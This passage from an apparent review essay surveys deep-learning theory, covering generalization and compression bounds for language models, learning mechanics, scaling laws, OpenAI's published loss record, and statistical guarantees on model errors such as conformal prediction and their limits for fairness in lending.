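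The first came from experiments with five-layer networks trained on MNIST digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds depend on how far the weights move during training, and the weights move further when there is more data. The weights were updated after every example, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch.

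The second problem is a mathematical proof that uses a very simple classifier. Each input has a few numbers that reveal its class and many that are pure noise. Training adds up the examples, counting one class as positive and the other as negative, so the weights contain the signal plus the accumulated noise of the training set. A positive score means a correct answer. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score and the noise adds almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the noise in the weights. On a training example, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32, for a total of about 36.

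If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the score becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets the entire altered set wrong, even though it is right about almost every new example. The noise is symmetric, so the altered set was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for nearly every training set paired with every classifier that training might produce, so it must cover this classifier paired with the altered set. The bound is therefore close to 1, even if every classifier in H generalizes well.

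Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to distinguish points on two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified every point in this altered set, though its error on ordinary test points was low.

The proof covers particular examples, not all networks, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works when developers add explicit regularization. It also assumes bounds that limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions. The proof would not apply to a bound that limited only how far the true error could exceed the training error, but the researchers knew of no technique that yields one. The proof does not contradict an older theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for a problem to be learnable, because, as *On the Generalization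 Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence may still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

### Compression bounds

In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, setting the classifier's noise weights to zero would give a simpler classifier with a good generalization bound. Compression bounds use this kind of simplification, and they are now the main way to get meaningful guarantees for large networks.

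Theorists start from a more flexible version of the simple bound. They give each model h a weight P(h) before training, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights of 1/|H| give back the simple bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. The usual choice is a weight of 2^−L for a model whose compressed file is L bits long, which makes the penalty L ln 2. No model is excluded, but complicated ones get a larger penalty. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models.

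Compression bounds differ for real and random labels. A file that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories almost certainly can't be much shorter than the labels themselves, which take up about 166,000 bits. The added term is then at least about 1.07, so the bound rightly gives no guarantee. Real labels follow patterns, so the file can be much smaller. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a guarantee that a network with millions of parameters is wrong on at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures.

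Generalization bounds are harder to prove for language models because the words in a text depend on each other and the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual next word a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples and capped the loss by mixing a little random guessing into the predictions. They compressed a model with 124 million parameters by letting training adjust only a small set of numbers that determined all the changes to its weights.

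The resulting bound proved that the model's top guess for the next token (a word or part of a word) is wrong at most 96.41 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. Even this modest guarantee required compressing the model so much that it often wrote ungrammatical text. For the same architecture trained in the normal way, the bound was vacuous.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) obtains a stronger result by counting tokens instead of documents. This gives far more examples, so the model needs less compression, and rounding each parameter to 3 or 4 bits is enough. The paper considers models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 and the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing.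 This means that the average probability (geometric mean) the model gives the actual next token is about 14 percent in training, and is guaranteed to be at least a little over 2 percent on new text. However, the new text must continue passages from the training text, so the guarantee does not cover entirely new passages.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent bounds. In its method, a "student" model generates random texts, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which of them the student will learn from. The random seed and the list of selections are enough to reproduce the student exactly, so the list serves as the compressed file. It stays short because a selection takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. The file takes around 1 bit per parameter. Using 1 bit instead of 3 in the rough calculation of Finzi and colleagues, with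 no loss from rounding, lowers the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7.

With this method, the bounds also become tighter as models grow, and larger models need smaller files to reach the same loss. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, which correctly predicted that the model would start to memorize. But the guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher that learned from real text, and calculating it requires training both models.

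Other researchers apply bounds only to what changes after the original training, since a model fixed beforehand adds nothing to the penalty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses the changes from training a model on problems with checkable answers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimized prompt, the instruction given to a model. Even a prompt can be too complex for the simple bound, which adds a term of 0.74 for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 examples if all prompts have equal weight. The paper therefore gives some prompts more weight in advance. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the approach to models that grade other models' answers.

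### Is generalization still a mystery?

Wilson, a co-author of the three papers on compressing language models, argues that such results remove much of the mystery. He says that memorization and double descent also occur in other models, and that theorists have had the tools to describe both for decades. His main example is a polynomial with very high powers of x and a penalty that increases with the power. It fits a straight line to data that lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. The polynomial can represent almost anything, but the penalty favors simple solutions, and Wilson thinks large networks generalize for the same reason. He proposes compressed size as the formal measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues had asked for.

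The polynomial's designer wrote the preference for simplicity into the objective, but most neural networks have no equivalent penalty. A compression bound starts from a finished network and proves that a simple model which fits the data will generalize, but it does not explain how training found a simple model among the many complicated ones that fit equally well. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

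As a partial answer, Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible parameters than complicated ones, so almost any search will find them. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, so that method may not be the main reason networks generalize. But he considers it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions.

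The missing explanation matters in practice because developers can calculate a compression bound only after training a model, when they could also test it. Qiu and colleagues leave deriving better training methods from their bounds to future work. Simon and colleagues propose learning mechanics, an average-case theory that starts from the training process.

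## What a theory of training can already predict

In physics, a mechanics describes how forces move objects. Simon and colleagues, who published their case for learning mechanics in April 2026 and revised it in November, treat training the same way. The parameters are the moving object and the gradient of the loss supplies the force. They want a theory that predicts measurable averages, such as the loss after a given amount of training, precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. They prefer such predictions to worst-case bounds.

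They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear operations | Hydrogen atom |
| Limits of infinite size | Infinitely wide layers | Ideal gas |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
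| Theories of training settings | Rules for the learning rate | Reynolds number, which indicates when a flow turns turbulent |
| Behaviour shared by different networks | Similar internal signals | Materials that behave alike near a phase change |

The fourteen authors are arguing for a research programme and cite results that several of them produced, so each result deserves a closer look.

### Strong patterns first

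A deep linear network is a neural network whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. A single layer could compute the same function, but several layers train differently because their weights multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations of training for such networks, assuming uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights. Under these assumptions, the network learns separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The strength of a pattern, s, measures how closely the two combinations go together in the data.

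The simplest case has one input x and two weights, a and b. The network predicts abx, and the right answer is sx. If the weights start out equal and the learning rate is very small, the product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is training time. The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u appears because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so a connection that is still weak grows slowly. As a result, u stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to its final value at time 1.3 for a pattern of strength 3, at 3.5 for strength 1 and at 23 for strength 0.1. A single layer starting from zero would get halfway on all three patterns at the same time, 0.7.

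Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. This partly explains how training finds a simple model among so many complicated ones, a question that compression bounds leave open. Smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier training steps all strengthen this tendency. Some researchers think the tendency helps networks generalize by separating signal from noise.

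The same order of learning can disadvantage small groups. The strength of a pattern is an average over all the training data, so a relationship that holds only for a small group of loan applicants will usually be weak. In this idealized model, a developer who stops training early would get a network that has learned the majority's patterns but not yet the small group's.

### Fixed features and learned features

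A network's features are the signals its inner layers compute from an input. In very wide networks, whether training changes these features depends on how the network scales its output.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of the signals of n neurons, multiplied by a scaling factor. At the start of training the weights are random and the signals partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n, and the customary factor is 1/√n. If training then has to change the output by 1, it is enough for every neuron's signal to shift by 1/√n in the helpful direction, because the sum then shifts by √n. With 10,000 neurons, each signal needs to move by only 0.01. As the width n grows towards infinity, the features stop changing, although the network still fits its training data. Theorists call this the lazy regime. If the factor is 1/n instead, every signal has to shift by about 1 however wide the network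 is, and the network learns new features, which theorists call the rich regime.

A small experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduced, shows both regimes in the same network of 200 neurons, trained to imitate a network of three. When the network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly changed, though the loss still fell.

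Lazy networks are much easier to analyse because their weights barely move during training. A linear approximation of the network around its starting weights therefore stays accurate, and training reduces to a form of regression that statisticians already understand. Theorists can then calculate the expected test error for a given task, and the calculation reproduces double descent. But it tends to overestimate how much data real networks need, because those networks learn features. Training a large language model from scratch is not lazy, but fine-tuning one (training it further on a narrower task) may be close to lazy.

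Results of this kind rest on the assumption that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation of an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. Nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

### The edge of stability

The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. A learning rate that works where sharpness is low can make training diverge where it is high.

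For a single weight w, the loss ½Sw² has curvature S and its minimum at w = 0. The gradient is Sw, so a step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηS)w. With η = 0.1 and S = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight jumps across the minimum but ends up closer to it. With S = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and the weight moves further away with every jump. The boundary between these two cases is S = 2/η, which is 20 here.

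In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that the sharpness doesn't stay well below 2/η, even when a cautious developer chooses a learning rate to keep it there. They trained three architectures on the CIFAR-10 pictures, using the whole training set for every step. At each learning rate they tried, the sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. Training didn't diverge, and the loss continued to fall.

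Alex Damian and colleagues gave a general explanation in 2022. In the example above the curvature is fixed, but in a network it depends on the other weights. Suppose it depends on a second weight v, so that the loss is ½S(v)w². The gradient for v is then ½S′(v)w², where S′(v) is the rate at which the curvature increases with v. Gradient descent moves v in the direction that lowers the curvature, by an amount proportional to w². When w starts to swing widely, these moves become large enough to bring the sharpness below 2/η, and the swings die down. The sharpness then slowly rises again, and this feedback keeps it near 2/η.

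The learning rate thus affects both the speed of training and how sharp the final solution can be, since it sets a limit on that sharpness. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues modelled the entire path of training, for several learning rules, as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. The predicted paths closely matched those of real networks.

The account is incomplete. Theorists have proved only for deep linear networks that sharpness rises during training, and they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. They also understand training on the whole data set much better than training on the small batches that developers normally use. Sharpness describes how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, not how an output responds to changes in the input, so a flat solution does not guarantee that a slightly misstated income will leave a credit score almost unchanged.

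### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Before training, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the network's width. They usually find good values by trying many, which is too expensive for the largest models. Under the usual rules, values tuned on a small model don't work well on a large one, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

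The number of inputs to each neuron explains most of this. Adam, a widely used learning rule, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. In a network of width n, a neuron adds up n weighted inputs. If every weight moves in the direction its gradient indicates and the inputs are of size 1, the sum changes by about ηn. At the same learning rate, a step therefore changes the sum 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256. Dividing the learning rate for these weights by the width cancels the effect.

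The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of such rules for every layer. The rules set the learning rate, the size of the starting weights and the scale of the output so that features change by a similar amount at any width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP in 2021. They found that every set of rules under which an infinitely wide network trains without diverging leads to either fixed or learned features. Of these sets, μP lets the features change the most.

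In 2022 Yang and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, at several widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width grew under the usual rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much computation as the training run.

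Hyperparameter transfer is the clearest case in which theory has replaced trial and error, but the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works at practical widths. It can work there only if the best learning rate converges quickly as networks grow. Later studies found that a few statistics of a network do converge quickly under μP and largely determine the best rate. The transferred settings are also tuned only for the measure the developer chose, normally the loss, and the learning rate that gives the lowest loss may not give the best calibration or the smallest gap between groups.

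### Scaling laws and their exponents

Scaling laws, unlike μP, came from measurement. In their simplest form, the loss L falls with the computing power C used for training as

L = (C₀/C)^α

where C₀ and the exponent α are numbers that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05 for language models. With this exponent, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

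Theorists can derive a power law if they can choose the data. Suppose a text contains patterns numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and failing to learn pattern k adds k^−(1+α) to a model's loss. A model that has learned the n most important patterns then has an extra loss of about n^−α/α. This is a power law in n, and its exponent comes directly from the assumption about how quickly the patterns become less important.

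For natural text, nobody knows the right list of patterns or how fast their importance declines. Other proposed explanations start from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, or from networks that pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. All of these explanations produce power laws, so observing a power law does not show which explanation is right. A better test would be to calculate the exponent before training. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings, though there was some progress in 2026. The measured exponents are not simple fractions, and they may depend on the architecture and the learning rule as well as on the data.

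### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released unusually detailed data on how the loss of the company's models has changed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use the loss from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, as a common measure of progress. The post covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training.

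The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The average (geometric mean) probability of the right token therefore rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

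The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier line to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 over those nine months, whereas the later line gives almost 0.12.

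A scaling law with steady growth in computing power would predict the opposite, a gradual slowdown. If computing power grew tenfold every year and the exponent were 0.05, the loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.71 and 0.64. With the same exponent, lowering the loss from 0.90 by 0.156 in one year would take about 45 times as much computing power, while lowering it by 0.022 would take 1.6 times as much. The true exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown, so these figures are only an illustration.

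However, the record does not refute scaling laws. A scaling law relates loss to computing power for models built in the same way, while OpenAI's chart shows loss by date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. Without that version, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, which would have moved OpenAI onto a different curve.

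One plausible explanation involves both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used computing power that was already available. This fits what the blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, having found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

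The measurement could also explain part of the pattern. The code test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method splits the same code into fewer tokens, the loss per token goes up even when the model predicts the code equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart could understate the earlier progress.

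Whatever the cause, the episode shows the weakness of relying on an empirical law that nobody can derive. Kepler's laws were also purely empirical until Newton explained them, which let astronomers calculate when planets would deviate from them. Scaling laws have no such explanation yet, so developers learn where one stops applying only when measurements depart from it. The lowest loss that any model could reach is also unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this as one of four problems that Pachocki's own post acknowledges.

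### From loss to ability

The link between loss and what a model can do is weaker still. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. But as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

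Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants.

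That omission is large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on an index of general capability rose about half as fast over time as the scores of the best open models. It is uncertain whether this also holds for the leading companies' models, but their recent record also points to a loose connection between loss and capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's researchers found that the loss of OpenAI's models had broken its trend while two broader measures of capability had not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

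### Objections to the programme

The most common doubt about a theory of deep learning is that capable people have looked for one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large, effective networks are fairly recent, that some of the regularities worth explaining appeared only with the latest increases in size, and that physicists, neuroscientists and others have since joined the search. Major sciences also took decades to develop. The dates of the five results described above support their reply, since the oldest is from 2014 and the others from 2017 or later. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

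A theory of one component can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, which partly answers sceptics' further objection that theorists understand only toy models, which are far simpler than a language model. μP is good evidence that such a partial theory can be useful. Scaling laws, which Simon and colleagues also cite, are weaker evidence because researchers found them by experiment. But the two best-understood types of toy model each leave out something essential. Deep linear networks can learn only linear functions of their inputs, and lazy networks do not learn features. A few solvable models avoid both restrictions, but each covers a special case.

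Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method generalizes better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks, so success must depend on structure in the data. The random-label experiment also supports this objection, since only the labels changed. Different architectures also become similar when they learn from the same data. For instance, image generators with different designs, trained on the same data, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

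Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much data has mattered in practice. They combined typical training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with typical public data sets from each of those years, trained models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient in computing power, while better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was small by current standards, and the ratio could differ for the largest models. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of training, and that their programme includes both. This is reasonable, but it means that the hardest part of the programme has barely begun. They note that images, sounds and texts share some statistical regularities, such as the power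 law that word frequencies follow, but these are far from enough to predict what a model learns.

### No guarantee of reliability or fairness

The most important objection for reliability and fairness is that a theory of training is too low-level to explain a model's behaviour, which is what its users care about. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal mechanisms of trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and character to psychology. They think all three are necessary, but accept that learning mechanics is the furthest from behaviour and cannot answer questions of meaning by itself.

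No result in this section yet guarantees reliability or fairness. Most concern the loss, which is an average, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose 5 percent of a lender's applicants belong to a minority. One loan model has a loss of 0.30 for everyone. Another has a loss of 0.28 for the majority and 0.68 for the minority, which also averages 0.30. For the minority, the second model is barely better than predicting a 50 percent risk of default for every applicant, which has a loss of 0.693. A scaling law that predicted the average loss exactly would give 0.30 for both models.

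The tests of AI agents showed that larger models are not always more consistent either. Learning mechanics could eventually predict other averages, such as the loss for each group or the calibration error after a given amount of training. A bank could then forecast a model's typical behaviour, but it still wouldn't know how badly the model could treat any one applicant.

### Could AI produce the theory first?

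Simon and colleagues argue that human work on the theory of neural networks is worthwhile even if AI models may soon understand these networks better than people do. They say that theory is already useful and that AI is unlikely to work out the rest suddenly and on its own. They expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. They add that people need a theory they can understand if they want to oversee AI systems.

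The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the forecast in this reply. In May an OpenAI model made a crucial finding on a geometry problem that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to solve, and AI models have since proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades. AI models have also produced proofs in learning theory. In December 2025 Mark Sellke and Steven Yin published results on whether more data always improves a model's average performance. Variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro derived all the proofs without any proof strategy from the two researchers, who checked them. The proofs show that more data always helps in some standard statistical problems, such as estimating the spread of a bell curve.

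Those problems are much simpler than a neural network, and mathematicians had already stated them exactly. In much of learning mechanics, the questions aren't yet exact. Simon and colleagues list ten open directions, and several need a definition instead of a proof: what a feature is, which measure of simplicity training favours, or when two networks have learned similar representations. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions describe real networks. AI may still help, because experiments on networks are cheap and quick, and AI agents can run them.

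AI could also improve models without explaining them. Pachocki considers it conceivable that fundamental advances in pretraining will arrive as soon as 2027, in an avalanche like the one in mathematics. If these advances are new methods that lower the loss, developers could adopt them as they did earlier methods, because they improved the score. That would increase the need for a theory that people can check. A proof found by AI would be as good a guarantee as one found by a person, provided that people understand what it covers.

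### Other mathematical approaches

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. It measures how much of the parameter space a solution takes up. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a low value means a simple solution that takes up a lot of the space. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a neural network it can be much lower. This makes precise Wilson's suggestion that simple solutions fill more of the parameter space.

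The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit the n training examples. It gives the most weight to the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the solution's loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient 5 lower. The learner gives more weight to this simpler solution up to about 4,200 examples, then switches to the more accurate one. Some researchers hope to explain sudden changes during the training of real networks in a similar way. However, gradient descent follows a single path through the parameters, so results about Bayesian learners do not automatically apply to it.

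Mathematicians are also organising to work on such questions. In September 2026 Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal in July, announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute has US$10 million in initial funding from Coefficient Giving. The institute aims to develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers.

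Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, argues that mathematics is critical to a rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations. He wants to know how to work out, from the numbers inside a network, what it has learned and how it makes decisions. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes plans to publish some results as lecture notes and blog posts, without waiting for peer review, because he sees the work as a race against the growing abilities of AI. The institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027.

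## What can be promised about a model's errors

A bank or hospital that uses a model needs a limit on how often the model will be wrong, and ideally a warning when it is probably wrong. Theories of training don't yet provide either. Statistics can provide both to some extent, even for a very complex model, because the proofs require only the model's outputs and some assumptions about where the cases come from.

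### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np = ln 20, or about 3. So with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1 percent. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16 percent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 2.2 percent for the failure-free record, because it also has to hold for error rates near one half.

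Very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model fails no more than once in a billion trials takes three billion trials without a failure, which would last 95 years at one per second. A much shorter test can't establish such a rate, because a model that fails once in 100,000 trials on average still has a 97 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

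These limits assume independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 tasks, each worded 30 ways, and the wording never affects the outcome. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to 3 percent. Developers also lose the guarantee if they fix every failure and rerun the same trials, because they have selected the model for passing those trials.

Distribution shift weakens the result further. Suppose a loan model fails only on one unusual kind of application. If such applications make up 1 in 10,000 test cases, the model has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials. If they later make up 1 in 100 applications, the model fails 1 percent of the time, ten times the limit that the test seemed to support. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that testers lack adequate measures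 of how much of the possible input they have covered. Monitoring a model in use is also difficult, because the right answer is often unknown at the time.

### Making probabilities match outcomes

A calibrated probability for each case is more useful than an overall failure rate, because staff can then check the doubtful cases. A common way to calibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. Developers divide the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out cases. For a yes-or-no prediction, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a probability of 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 percent (3 to 1). If one number is not enough, developers can fit a flexible rising curve instead, but this takes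 more data.

Other methods estimate how much a prediction depends on chance events in training, for example by training several networks from different starting weights and comparing their predictions. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on cases like those in training, but none of the four based on deep learning consistently gave higher uncertainty for cases far from the training data, where a warning matters most. The study used only three data sets, and Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalizing from them.

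Calibration alone does not solve this problem. Suppose s of N similar past borrowers defaulted. The unbiased estimate of default risk is s/N, which is 100 percent if the only similar borrower defaulted. A more cautious estimate is (s + 1)/(N + 2), which gives 67 percent in that case and 50 percent when there are no similar borrowers. The two estimates nearly agree when there is plenty of data. With little data, the cautious estimate avoids extreme values, but it is biased and therefore never perfectly calibrated.

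### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a loan model and a target of 90 percent.

1. Developers set aside 999 past loans that they did not use in training.
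2. They score each loan as one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so an outcome that the model rated unlikely gets a high score.
3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. Its position is 90 percent of 999 + 1, rounded up if necessary.
4. For a new applicant, they list every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.62, the list contains every outcome with a probability of at least 0.38. An applicant with a predicted default risk of 30 percent gets the list "repay", and one with a risk of 45 percent gets "repay or default". A bank could have a person review cases where the list contains both outcomes.

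The proof assumes that the 999 old loans and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. Grefsrud and colleagues note that this is slightly weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one population. If there are no ties, the new loan's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The list contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90 percent. This holds whatever the model's quality, but a poor model's lists are less informative.

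The 90 percent is an average over both possible sets of calibration loans and new applicants. With a particular set of 999 loans, the long-run rate will usually lie between 88 and 92 percent.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so a threshold set on the 2013 loans that Shoeibi and colleagues studied would carry no guarantee for the 2016 loans, when the recorded default rate was higher. If developers know how the mix of applicants has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new applicants. Another method adjusts the threshold after every error and keeps the long-run error rate on target under any shift, but it needs prompt feedback, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

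### Ninety percent for whom?

A 90 percent guarantee over all applicants can hold even when the lists are much less reliable for some groups than for others. If the lists are right for 95 percent of people in a group that makes up four fifths of applicants and for 70 percent of the rest, the overall rate is 90 percent (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70). If fewer than 10 percent of borrowers default, a lender could also meet the target by listing only "repay" for everyone, but the lists would then be wrong for every defaulter.

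Ideally the guarantee would hold for every applicant given everything the lender knows about them. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved between 2012 and 2014 that without further assumptions, only useless predictions can meet this standard. When a characteristic such as income varies continuously, a sample almost never contains anyone with exactly the new applicant's value. The lender therefore can't rule out from the data that people with that value behave differently from everyone else. For the guarantee to hold in every such population, a method's predictions must include each possible outcome at least 90 percent of the time for almost every applicant, whatever data it is given. If the prediction is a range for a number, such as the amount a lender will lose, that range is infinitely wide on average.

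A more modest goal is for the lists to be right 90 percent of the time for every conceivable group that makes up at least 5 percent of applicants. Lists that are right 99.5 percent of the time overall meet this goal, because even if all the errors fall on one such group, they affect at most a tenth of it. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude approach.

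Developers can do better for groups they name in advance. The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases. A small group then gets a less stable threshold, and with fewer than nine cases the method can guarantee 90 percent coverage only by listing every outcome. Other methods cover overlapping groups, such as women and people under 30, without splitting the data into ever smaller cells. Multicalibration similarly corrects probabilities until they are approximately calibrated in every group on a long list. All these remedies require someone to choose the groups, and most require data on who belongs to them, which lenders often don't have.

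### Removing doubtful claims from a model's answers

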